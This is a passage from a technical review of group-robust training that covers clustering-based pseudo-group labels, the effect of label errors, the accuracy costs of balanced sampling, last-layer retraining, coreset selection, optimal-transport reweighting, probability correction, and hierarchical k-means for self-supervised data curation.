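Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels. The researchers tried k-means and three other algorithms, and suggest that these failed because the groups differed so much in size. They then plotted the heatmap data in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand, knowing which shortcut they were looking for. Even so, they obtained no usable labels for four of the nine sets.

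The quality of the other labels varied widely. The worst case was a set of faces in which most faces with an opaque watermark were smiling. The cluster meant to hold unsmiling faces with an opaque watermark contained 30 images, but only six belonged there, a purity of 20%. The true group had ten images, so the cluster also missed four.

The next table gives average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups. In cells with two figures, the first is for true labels and the second is for cluster labels.

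| Data and shortcut | Purity of minority clusters (%) | Before correction | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two minorities: background brightness | 100, 82 | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, one minority: background brightness | 100 | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
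| Smiling faces: watermark | 20, 58 | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Tumour slides: hospital's colour cast | 82 | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Ovarian follicles: size | 76, 63 | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

Cluster labels gave a lower score than true labels in 14 of the 20 comparisons and a higher one in five. Deep feature reweighting, the method closest to balanced sampling, gained 5.9 points on average with true labels and 2.0 with cluster labels. On the tumour slides, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6% with true labels but lowered it to 38.6% with cluster labels. Both ClArC methods also lowered worst-group accuracy when they used cluster labels. The minority cluster in that dataset was 82% pure, but the two clusters of healthy tissue were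 only 71% and 65% pure, so checking only the minority cluster would have missed the problem.

Individual differences in the table are unreliable, because in most sets the researchers had only two validation images per minority group for choosing among models. For example, on the first set of squares the cluster labels were almost perfect, yet RR-ClArC scored seven points higher with them than with the true labels. The comparison also omits the sets on which clustering failed completely, which makes the cluster labels look better than they are.

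CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine sets, even when the other methods used true labels. However, its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. CFKD therefore avoids group labels but needs another source of unbiased judgement.

Some clusters followed features that nobody had planned to study. In a hair-colour task with sex as the intended shortcut, images often grouped by background colour. In one set of tumour slides, the algorithm picked out a few images with a black bar across them, all of which showed healthy tissue. These features may have been additional shortcuts, but the researchers had no labels to check this. The clusters also depended on which layer of the network supplied the heatmaps. The researchers found by trial and error that a middle layer worked best for the squares and one of the last two layers worked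 best for the other sets.

### Missed examples and false flags

Kumar, whose method flags images when blurring them changes the network's prediction, argues that missing a minority example does far more damage than wrongly flagging a majority one. The reasoning is that a false flag merely gives extra weight to an example the network already handles well. On Waterbirds, the method produced these pseudo-groups:

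| Pseudo-group | Majority | Minority | Minority fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds, flagged | 256 | 130 | 34% |
| Landbirds, not flagged | 3,242 | 54 | 1.6% |
| Waterbirds, flagged | 37 | 39 | 51% |
| Waterbirds, not flagged | 1,020 | 17 | 1.6% |

Drawing equally from these four pseudo-groups raises the minority's total share from 5% to 22%, whereas drawing equally from the true groups would raise it to 50%. Correcting only the method's false flags would bring the share to 51%, while correcting only its misses would bring it to just 26%. Among landbirds, correcting one miss would raise the minority's share about 1.6 times as much as correcting one false flag, but there are nearly five times as many false flags.

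A landbird on water that the clustering misses appears about a third as often as it would under uniform sampling, and the network sees fewer different minority images at the higher rate. Kumar's experiment did not vary the two errors separately, so it does not settle which hurts accuracy more. It did find that a 22% share produced about four-fifths of the gain in worst-group accuracy that the true groups did.

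False flags become more harmful as the minority gets smaller. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, analysed two equal classes, each with a minority group that makes up a share π of all the data. If a fraction p of the attribute labels is wrong, the share of the data that carries each minority label is

π_p = (1 − p)π + p(1/2 − π)

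After balancing on these labels, each true minority group has a share of

(1 − p)π / (4π_p) + pπ / (4(1/2 − π_p))

For π = 1% and p = 5%, correctly labeled minority examples make up 0.95% of the data, while mislabeled majority examples make up 2.45%. Each minority group therefore makes up 7% of the balanced data instead of 25%. Correcting every mislabeled minority example would raise this only to 7.2%, but correcting every mislabeled majority example would restore it to 25%.

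Stromberg and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and under simplifying assumptions about the embeddings, subsampling and reweighting lose the same amount of worst-group accuracy as label errors increase. At p = 50%, neither does better than standard training. In experiments that retrained only the final layer, label errors made both methods worse on CelebA and MultiNLI. With 10% of the attribute labels wrong, they did worse than a method that ignored those labels and gave extra weight to examples that a simple classifier got wrong. Label errors had little effect on Waterbirds because its retraining data were already balanced.

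Mistakes can also be systematic. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, infer the attribute by comparing the training data with a second data set that has a different mix of groups. On CelebA, most of the method's errors were short-haired women misclassified as men. The blond women among them end up in the pseudo-group for blond men, so resampling adds more examples of blond women, a group that was already too large.

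Subsampling with these pseudo-groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on CelebA, compared with 78.5% when the errors of a standard network defined the groups. The newer method generally missed fewer minority examples and wrongly flagged fewer others, so either improvement could explain the gain.

False flags occasionally help, as when Just Train Twice flagged waterbirds on water, which offset the shortage of waterbirds. Kumar's claim may hold for a single example, but a low rate of false flags can dilute a rare minority more than a high rate of misses does.

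### Accurate labels for the wrong groups

Balancing can fail even when every group label is correct. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex did not close the gap. Later work traced the gap to chest drains and ECG wires. The model used these to predict disease, and they appeared at different rates in men and women.

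To reproduce this situation, they gave each example a label, a shortcut attribute and a second attribute. In their X-ray task, the label was fluid around the lungs, the shortcut was a pacemaker and the second attribute was the patient's sex. The shortcut matched the label in 95% of examples from one sex and 80% from the other, and in half of the test examples. They built similar tasks from handwritten digits, CelebA and CivilComments, and tried different groupings on all four tasks.

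The next table shows the results for group DRO and resampling, averaged over the four data sets. The accuracy columns compare the two values of the second attribute, such as men and women. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resampled training data and evenly balanced data, which is zero when the two have the same distribution.

| Groups used for balancing | Lower of the two accuracies (%) | Gap (points) | Divergence from even data |
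|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5 | 6.4 | 0.527 |
| Second attribute | 69.4 | 7.2 | 0.527 |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9 | 7.4 | 0.527 |
| Random | 69.3 | 7.5 | 0.527 |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9 | 3.2 | 0.113 |
| All three | 79.2 | 2.0 | 0 |

Balancing the combinations of shortcut and label, with or without sex, reduced the gap between the sexes the most. Balancing by sex alone could not help because the data already had equal numbers of men and women, so the shortcut still matched the label just as often. Balancing shortcut and label removes that correlation, but only a fifth of the examples in which the two disagree come from the sex with the stronger correlation. Adding sex to the grouping corrects this imbalance.

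Alloula and colleagues report that grouping by the second attribute harmed overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. The experiments included two methods that change the network instead of the sampling. The harm shown in the table is about one percentage point, less than the variation between random seeds, so it is safer to conclude only that these groups brought no benefit. A difference in accuracy between two clusters is therefore not enough reason to balance them.

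A coarse grouping can work if it captures the cause of the errors. When the researchers used just two groups, split by whether the shortcut matched the label, the lower group accuracy was 77.2%. Methods that flag a biased network's errors are meant to produce the same split.

The benefits also persisted despite many labelling errors. Performance declined once more than 10% of the shortcut-and-label group assignments were wrong, but at 50% the lower accuracy was 74.1%, still above standard training. Stromberg and colleagues found sharp losses from such errors, and the difference may come from the size of the minority, which was 12.5% of the data here. By their formula, with 5% errors, two minority groups that each start at 6.25% of the data would each make up about 18% of the balanced data, compared with 7% for groups that start at 1%.

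### Choosing the number of clusters

Drawing equally from each cluster amounts to uniform sampling when there is only one cluster. The same is true when every example is its own cluster, even though each cluster then contains only one group. Balancing has an effect only between these extremes. Too few clusters mix the groups, while too many can split the majority into several clusters that each get an equal share of the draws.

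Alloula and colleagues found that finer groups made little difference. Accuracy was 77.8% when they randomly split each combination of shortcut and label in two, and 77.9% without the split. This is weak evidence about clustering, because splitting every group into the same number of parts leaves each group's total share unchanged. A clustering algorithm might instead divide the majority into nine clusters and leave the minority in one, which would give the minority 10% of the draws.

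Seo and colleagues' pseudo-attribute method worked with any k of at least 4. This may be because it gives little weight to clusters with low loss, and extra clusters split from the majority group usually have low loss. Merging similar clusters, as DynamiCS does, is another safeguard against such splits. The silhouette score helps to find compact, well-separated clusters, but clusters based on brightness can also score highly.

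### Checks before training

Labelling a small random sample from each cluster gives an estimate of the minority's share when training draws equally from every cluster. The estimate is the average of the minority's fractions in these samples. Sampling within each cluster matters because a random sample of the whole data set may contain almost nothing from the small clusters. If 10 of 50 examples from a cluster belong to the minority, the estimated fraction for that cluster is 20%, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

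The same sample is much worse at revealing misses. In Kumar's data, 1.6% of the unflagged landbirds belonged to the minority, so 50 random images from that pseudo-group would include none of them 44% of the time. Finding them takes a larger sample or a targeted search, for instance among the images the network is least confident about.

Repeating the clustering with different random seeds tests its stability. The adjusted Rand index compares two clusterings by counting the pairs of examples they both put together or both keep apart. It is 1 for identical clusterings and close to 0 for chance agreement. Low agreement means the clusters depend partly on the seed. Stable clusters may still be the wrong groups, for example if they separate examples by brightness. Repeating the comparison with another layer of the network and another number of clusters also helps.

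Groups whose embeddings overlap will probably fail these checks, but that may matter less than it seems. In fine-tuning experiments, *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found that a group's share of the data had little effect on its accuracy when its embeddings overlapped heavily with the other group's.

Another control is to shuffle the cluster labels within each class, keeping cluster sizes the same, and retrain. If the shuffled clusters raise worst-group accuracy as much as the real ones, the improvement came from something other than the groups, such as a change in class balance or more careful tuning.

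## What balanced sampling costs in accuracy

Raising worst-group accuracy usually lowers average accuracy. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports both for standard training, group DRO and the paper's own method, deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the final layer on balanced data. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

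| Test set | Standard training | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 92.9 / 94.2 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 | 69.9 / 88.9 |

Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training photographs. Last-layer retraining raised accuracy on them by about 41 points, which alone would add only 0.35 points to average accuracy. The average fell by 4.0 points, so accuracy on the other photographs must have dropped by about 4.4 points.

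Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the shortcut helps on most examples. The rest can come from training on fewer examples, memorising repeated ones or predicting rare labels too often. Developers can reduce all three problems.

### Giving up a useful clue

Suppose a bird's shape indicates the right class 90% of the time, the background does so 95% of the time, and the two clues err independently. The rule with the highest average accuracy follows the background, so it is right 95% of the time overall but always wrong when bird and background do not match. A rule that uses only the shape is right 90% of the time in every group. Switching to it lowers average accuracy by five points, and no training method can avoid that drop with these two clues while the background stays this reliable. If the background matches less than 90% of the time where the model is used, the shape rule is also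 more accurate on average.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy when they reduced a network's reliance on texture, which helps to identify objects in ordinary photographs. They took a network trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer on stylised versions of the images, which keep the shapes but scramble the textures. On test images whose shape and texture conflict, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. When they retrained on a mixture of ordinary and stylised images, the share was 30.6% and accuracy was 74.5%. Partial balancing therefore kept most of the shift towards shape while reducing accuracy by 1.5 percentage points instead of 10.9.

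### Discarding and repeating examples

In 2021, Idrissi and colleagues tested whether simple balancing could match more elaborate methods. They balanced either the classes or the groups, by subsampling or oversampling, and compared the results with standard training, Just Train Twice and group DRO on the four standard test sets. For each method and test set, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each one five times. The table shows averages over the test sets, except for the last column, which gives median times.

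| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Loss if average accuracy selects the model (points) | Loss with weak regularisation (points) | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.5 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 39 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 19.7 | 9.9 | 74 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 24.4 | 8.5 | 19 |
| Class oversampling | 76.2 | 13.1 | 6.5 | 39 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 5 |
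| Group oversampling | 78.4 | 17.2 | 12.0 | 33 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 14.9 | 10.3 | 39 |

Group labels mattered most for choosing the final model. The best balancing method that used them in training scored 2.6 points higher than the best method that did not. When the validation set had no group labels, so that settings and stopping point had to be chosen by average accuracy, every method lost at least ten points. A developer who has only a few group labels should therefore use them in the validation set first.

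Group DRO's lead comes from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and the best balancing method scored 69.6%. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO averaged 81.3%. Balancing the groups of MultiNLI by subsampling leaves only 4.4% of the sentence pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is too drastic, since negation words are rare and provide only a weak shortcut.

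With weaker regularisation, group subsampling lost little, while oversampling lost 12 points, as expected, since large models cancel the effect of weights (see the section on removing and reweighting data). Oversampling did best when training stopped early. On Waterbirds, its best run lasted three epochs, by which time the network had trained on each waterbird on land about 64 times but on only about 64% of the landbirds on land.

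In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks without early stopping, until they fitted the training data almost completely. They balanced only the classes, which requires no group labels. On CelebA and CivilComments, as training went on, worst-group accuracy under oversampling and reweighting collapsed to a level no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfitted the minority group within the rarer class, such as blond men in CelebA, whose few photographs came up again and again.

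Class subsampling avoids the repetition but can shrink a group that is already small. Waterbirds has 3.3 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, so balancing the classes cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and their share of the data from 3.8% to 2.5%. In CelebA the only small group, blond men, belongs to the rarer class, so class subsampling keeps all of them and raises their share from 0.9% to 2.9%. Class subsampling improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA and reduced it on Waterbirds.

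LaBonte and colleagues therefore combined the two in a mixture method, which discards examples of the common class until the classes reach a chosen ratio and then draws equally from both classes. CivilComments has nearly eight non-toxic comments for each toxic one. At a ratio of 3 to 1, each toxic comment is drawn three times as often as each remaining non-toxic one, instead of nearly eight times as often. This ratio gave the best worst-group accuracy on CivilComments (77.6%, with four groups instead of 16). On Waterbirds, a ratio of 2 to 1 reached 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for oversampling alone. On CelebA, subsampling alone remained best at 74.1%.

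LaBonte and colleagues could also choose among these balancing methods without group labels. On all three datasets, selecting by accuracy on the worse of the two classes led to the same method as selecting by worst-group accuracy. This qualifies the finding of Idrissi and colleagues, who used average accuracy when they had no group labels. But LaBonte and colleagues had an easier test, because they were choosing a balancing method, not when to stop training.

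With a suitable form of class balancing, larger pretrained models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, even among models that fitted all their training data. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable form of it, increasing model size either made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues' finding that wide CelebA networks did worse under reweighting therefore does not apply to every fine-tuned model.

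### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing Waterbirds networks on birds against a plain grey background:

| Training data | Worst-group accuracy, normal test images (%) | Same, grey background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
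| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network that had never seen a mismatched background recognised the birds almost as well as one trained without backgrounds. Its embeddings contained the necessary information, but the final layer put too much weight on the background. Deep feature reweighting therefore replaces only that layer:

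1. Train the whole network in the standard way on all the training data.
2. Subsample the groups in a held-out set with group labels.
3. Train a new final layer on this balanced set by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with ten different random subsets and average the resulting layers.

The balanced subsets are tiny, with 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA. The first stage uses all the training data, so the small size of the balanced set does not harm the embeddings. This is probably one reason last-layer retraining scored higher than group subsampling of the whole network on Waterbirds (92.9% against 89.1%), though last-layer retraining also trains on validation data that subsampling uses only for tuning.

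Last-layer retraining fails if the network never learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label in every training image, the embeddings held much less usable information about the vehicle. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). They found that it could raise worst-group accuracy but left models susceptible to spurious correlations.

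Deep feature reweighting needs group labels for the held-out set. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reported that balancing the classes was often enough, and that retraining on a held-out part of the ordinary training data could substantially improve worst-group accuracy. Its method, SELF, retrains on selected examples, such as those on which the network and an earlier version of it disagree. SELF used labels for less than 3% of the held-out examples and came close to deep feature reweighting, but it still used group labels to select the model.

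The second of those findings was puzzling, since a random part of the training data has the same imbalance as the rest. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) largely explain it in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected that training pulls each class's embeddings toward a mean dominated by the majority, and that held-out examples escape this, but they found no such collapse within normal training times. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining clearly improved results only when the held-out set was better balanced than the original training set, and did harm when it was worse balanced.

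The 2023 gains came from other sources. On Waterbirds, the held-out examples came from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, class oversampling had damaged the starting networks, so retraining had more to repair. On CelebA, class-balanced retraining made a badly reweighted network perform as well as the best class-balanced network, so the damage was apparently confined to the final layer.

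Hill and colleagues also found that last-layer retraining left average accuracy close to that of standard training. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, however, average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points. Complete balance is not always best, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI declined as the groups approached equal size.

Some methods balance the groups without appearing to. Automatic feature reweighting, which Hill and colleagues analyse, retrains the last layer with the weights

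ω_i ∝ β_y exp(−γ p̂_i)

where β_y is one over the number of held-out examples in the class, p̂_i is the probability that the first network gave to the correct label, and γ ≥ 0 sets the strength. With γ = 4, an example at p̂ = 0.10 gets 35 times the weight of one at p̂ = 0.99. The examples with low probabilities mostly belong to minority groups, so the weights raise those groups' shares. With γ = 0, only class balancing remains.

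### Small subsets chosen by difficulty

Developers also discard data to save computing time, usually without considering groups. A coreset is a small subset meant to train a network nearly as well as the full data. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five ways of scoring examples to choose a coreset, using ten data sets with known shortcuts, in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*. One score, EL2N, is the distance between a trained network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so it is high for examples that are hard for the network. Another is the distance between an example's embedding in a pretrained network and the nearest k-means centre, so it is low for typical examples.

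One measure of a shortcut's strength is the largest value of P(a | y) / P(a) over all labels y and attributes a. The value is 1 when label and attribute are independent, and 2 when two equally common attributes match two equally common labels perfectly. On a version of UrbanCars in which objects are the only shortcut for predicting the type of car, a random 10% of the data had a value of 1.92. The hardest 10% by EL2N had a value of 1.54, and the easiest 10% had a value of 2.0. Selecting the examples nearest to the cluster centres, or those farthest from them, hardly changed the value.

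The next table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent for networks trained on subsets containing 40% of the data. The classes in each subset are as balanced as the data allow.

| Test set | Random | Equal groups | Hardest (EL2N) | Easiest (EL2N) | Farthest from centres | Nearest to centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 83.3 | 74.6 | 30.2 | 50.9 | 37.1 |
| CelebA | 58.9 | 71.1 | 38.3 | 79.0 | 41.7 | 78.9 |
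| MultiNLI | 60.5 | 57.6 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 55.2 | 58.3 |
| CivilComments | 77.4 | 72.0 | 63.0 | 43.2 | 77.8 | 79.3 |

Selecting the hardest examples by EL2N gave higher worst-group accuracy than selecting at random on six of the ten data sets, the same on one, and lower on three. Selecting the easiest did worse than random on all but CelebA. When the groups are unknown, picking hard examples is therefore risky, and picking easy ones is usually a mistake.

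When the subset is only a few per cent of the data, the hardest examples still have the weakest shortcut, but networks trained on them do badly both on average and on the worst group. Training on the easiest examples often gives good average accuracy, which hides the near absence of minority examples. To separate difficulty from group balance, Dharmasiri and colleagues fixed the number of examples from each group and varied only which ones they took. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, taking the hardest examples from each group gave similar or lower worst-group accuracy than taking random ones. Some hard examples are mislabelled or very unusual, and a small subset has few other examples to offset them. Leaving out the hardest 3% before selecting helped in several of the cases where accuracy had collapsed.

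### Weights for individual examples

If members of the same group differ this much in value, weighting each example separately might improve on weighting whole groups. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose such a method, POTER, in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. It starts from a reference set of correctly labelled validation examples from the groups where the shortcut fails, such as waterbirds on land.

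Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution of mass onto another as cheaply as possible. Within each class, POTER spreads one unit of mass evenly over the training examples and another over the reference examples. The cost of moving mass between two examples is the squared distance between their embeddings. Solving the problem yields a number f_i for each training example, which measures how fast the total cost would rise if that example had more mass. It is high for examples far from the reference set and for those in regions that the training data already crowd. The weight is then

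w_i ∝ exp(−f_i / τ)

so lowering f_i by 2τ multiplies the weight by 7.4. POTER scales the weights to give each class the same total, caps the largest ones, and trains a single network by drawing examples in proportion to them.

On Waterbirds, the average weights of the four groups imply these shares of the draws:

| Group | Average weight | Share of draws (%) | Average weight for equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
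| Landbirds on land | 0.31 | 23 | 0.34 |
| Landbirds on water | 6.32 | 24 | 6.5 |
| Waterbirds on land | 10.19 | 12 | 21.4 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1.87 | 41 | 1.13 |

Waterbirds on land get about half the weight that full balancing would give them. Weights also vary widely within groups. The middle half of waterbirds on land have weights from 0.91 to 16.07, and a waterbird whose background mixes land and water gets more weight than one on open water.

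With clean labels, the extra detail improved accuracy little. On Waterbirds, POTER scored 90.9% on the worst group and 92.7% on average, while group DRO, using group labels for all the training data, scored 90.6% and 92.7%. On CelebA, POTER scored 90.4% on the worst group and 91.2% on average, compared with 89.3% and 92.6% for group DRO. POTER's practical advantage with clean labels is that it needs group labels only for the validation set. Even with a tenth of the reference set, about 60 images, it scored 89.8% on the worst group of Waterbirds.

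Wrong labels made a much larger difference. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels, POTER kept a worst-group accuracy of 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA, while group DRO fell to 52.2% and 54.8%. Mislabelled examples have high losses, which distort group DRO's weighting, but POTER does not use the loss. A landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird has an embedding far from those of real waterbirds on land, so POTER gives it little weight. On CivilComments with the same noise, however, POTER scored slightly lower than automatic feature reweighting, at 63.1% against 63.3%.

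Jo and colleagues also replaced the transport calculation with the distance to the nearest reference examples, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 76.7%. But judging by the average weights, the two minority groups then supplied only 9% of the draws, compared with 36% under POTER. Much of POTER's advantage may therefore come from drawing the minority groups more often rather than from choosing better examples within each group. Giving every example its group's average POTER weight would separate the two effects.

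### Correcting the probabilities

Balancing the classes also changes what a model's outputs mean. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives classifies 80% of each correctly, and a clinic uses it on 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The model flags 80 people who have the disease and 180 who don't, so only 31% of those it flags have it. Its accuracy is 80%, while labeling everyone healthy would give 90%.

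A simple correction follows from Bayes' rule. Let π be the share of positives in training, and p(x | y) the distribution of inputs with label y. A well-calibrated model's odds, meaning the probability of a positive divided by that of a negative, are

P(1 | x) / P(0 | x) = [p(x | 1) / p(x | 0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

If the share of positives is π′ where the model is used, and p(x | y) is the same, then only the last factor changes. The corrected odds are therefore

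odds′ = odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

If a model is trained on 50% positives and used where 10% are positive, the correction multiplies its output odds by (0.1/0.9)/(0.5/0.5) = 1/9. An output of 0.8 has odds of 4, which become 4/9, a probability of about 0.31. A positive is the more likely answer only when the output exceeds 0.9. With more than two classes, the correction multiplies each class's probability by π′_k/π_k, its share in use divided by its share in training, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

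The correction recovers average accuracy by making the model predict the rare class less often, so the model loses some of the accuracy it gained on that class from balancing. After class balancing on CelebA, for example, the correction would raise the cut-off for "blond" from 0.5 to 0.85, and the model would miss more blond men. If a missed case is worse than a false alarm, a developer can report the corrected probability and still use a lower cut-off for decisions.

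The formula requires p(x | y) to stay fixed, but joint balancing changes the mix of examples within each class. For example, a Waterbirds model trained on four equal groups might give "waterbird" a probability of 0.8. Correcting only for the share of waterbirds (23%) gives 0.55. For data like the original training set, the correct probability also depends on the background. Multiplying the model's odds by 1,057/184 gives 0.96 over water, and multiplying them by 56/3,498 gives 0.06 over land. This fuller correction restores average accuracy, but it does so by reintroducing the background shortcut that balancing was meant to remove.

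The condition can also fail when the population changes. If a bank's default rate rises because poorer people start to apply, the people who default no longer resemble earlier defaulters, and changing the odds by a constant factor gives wrong probabilities. Whether p(x | y) stays fixed depends on the causal structure of the data, which also affects which fairness penalty to choose (see the section on why balanced data can still give an unfair model).

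If the estimate of π′ is wrong, the corrected output will be wrong too. For example, if π′ is estimated at 10% but 20% of cases are positive, the output of 0.8 is corrected to 0.31 when it should be 0.5. Overconfidence is harder to correct. A network that has memorised repeated examples may give 0.999 where 0.8 would be right, and multiplying the odds by 1/9 lowers that only to 0.991. If a large network has fitted all its training data, so that the class weights no longer affect it, dividing its odds by nine corrects for a shift that the weights did not cause.

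## Clustered sampling for image pretraining

Many image networks first learn from unlabelled photographs, and developers then adapt them to particular tasks. The first stage is called self-supervised learning, and its main product is a network that computes useful embeddings. In DINOv2, a widely used method of this kind, a student network receives several crops of a photograph and learns to match the output of a teacher network, which is a slowly updated copy of the student. Researchers usually evaluate the embeddings by keeping the network fixed and training a linear classifier on them. Another test is k-nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each test image the most common label among the labelled images with the closest embeddings.

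Without labels there are no classes to balance, but imbalance still does damage. Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, resampled ImageNet so that the sizes of its 1,000 classes followed a power law with exponent α. They then trained networks on the images without the labels:

| α | 0 (original ImageNet) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
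| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 82.7 | 79.0 | 74.2 | 57.0 |

If the size of the r-th largest class is proportional to 1/r^α, then at α = 2 the largest class supplies 61% of the images and the ten largest supply 94%. ImageNet has only about 1,300 images per class, so a set this skewed must either be very small or repeat images from the largest classes hundreds of times. Some of the drop may therefore come from a loss of variety rather than from the imbalance itself.

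### Why one round of k-means is not enough

Running k-means on the embeddings and drawing equally from each cluster balances the subjects of the images only if each subject occupies about the same number of clusters. When Vo and colleagues divided a large web collection into 10,000 clusters, 300 of them contained images of websites. Equal draws would make websites 3% of the sample, while a subject with a single cluster would make up 0.01%.

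Their small example shows how this happens. It divides 5,000 points spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1 on a line, two points at 2 and two at 3 into three clusters. A person would put the centres at 1, 2 and 3, for a total squared distance of 16.7. K-means can reduce the total to about 5.2 (the paper gives 6.0) by splitting the large group at 1 and merging the two small ones, with centres at 0.95, 1.05 and 2.5. Equal draws from these clusters would take two-thirds of the sample from the group that was already dominant.

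A result by Zador describes the general pattern. If the data have density p in d dimensions and there are many centres, k-means places the centres with a density proportional to

p^(d/(d+2))

In one dimension the exponent is 1/3, so a region 1,000 times as dense as another gets only 10 times as many centres per unit of length. As d grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the density of centres becomes nearly proportional to the density of the data. Drawing equally from the clusters has roughly the same effect as the tempered rule with α = d/(d+2), which in high dimensions is close to uniform random sampling.

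One way to spread the centres more evenly is to minimise a higher power of the distance than the square. This gives more influence to the points furthest from each centre and less to the number of points nearby. However, the best centre of a cluster is then no longer the mean of its points, and finding it takes a lot of computation for large collections.

### Clustering the centres again

Vo and colleagues instead apply ordinary k-means to its own centres. The centres are spread more evenly than the data, so a second round produces centres that are more even still. After T rounds their density is proportional to

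p^((d/(d+2))^T)

which approaches a uniform density as T grows. The table shows how many times as many centres a region gets if it is 1,000 times as dense as another.

| Dimensions | 1 round | 4 rounds | 31 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 316 | 28 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 873 | 591 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 986 | 946 | 660 |

The relevant d is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary, which can be far smaller than the length of an embedding. Even so, a handful of rounds may not be enough, and each round leaves fewer centres for the next to work on. The method, hierarchical k-means, therefore repeats the clustering within each level:

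1. Run k-means on the embeddings of all images to get the lowest level of clusters.
2. Run k-means on the centres of that level to get a smaller number of larger clusters.
3. From each of the larger clusters, take the few points nearest its centre. Run k-means on these points alone, then assign every point at this level to the nearest new centre.
4. Repeat step 3, typically ten times, and then go back to step 2 to build the next level.

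Step 3, which Vo and colleagues call resampling, works because taking a few points from every cluster gives a set distributed roughly like the centres. It also usefully keeps all the points available for the next repetition. The main experiment ran k-means 31 times. The last column of the table shows the best case for 31 runs, because the resampled points only approximate the distribution of the centres.

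One simulation used 9,000 points on a square, some spread evenly and the rest in three dense clumps. Plain k-means put most of its 300 centres in the clumps. Three levels of k-means with resampling spread the centres almost as evenly as 300 points drawn uniformly at random, while two other algorithms, DBSCAN and agglomerative clustering, did not.

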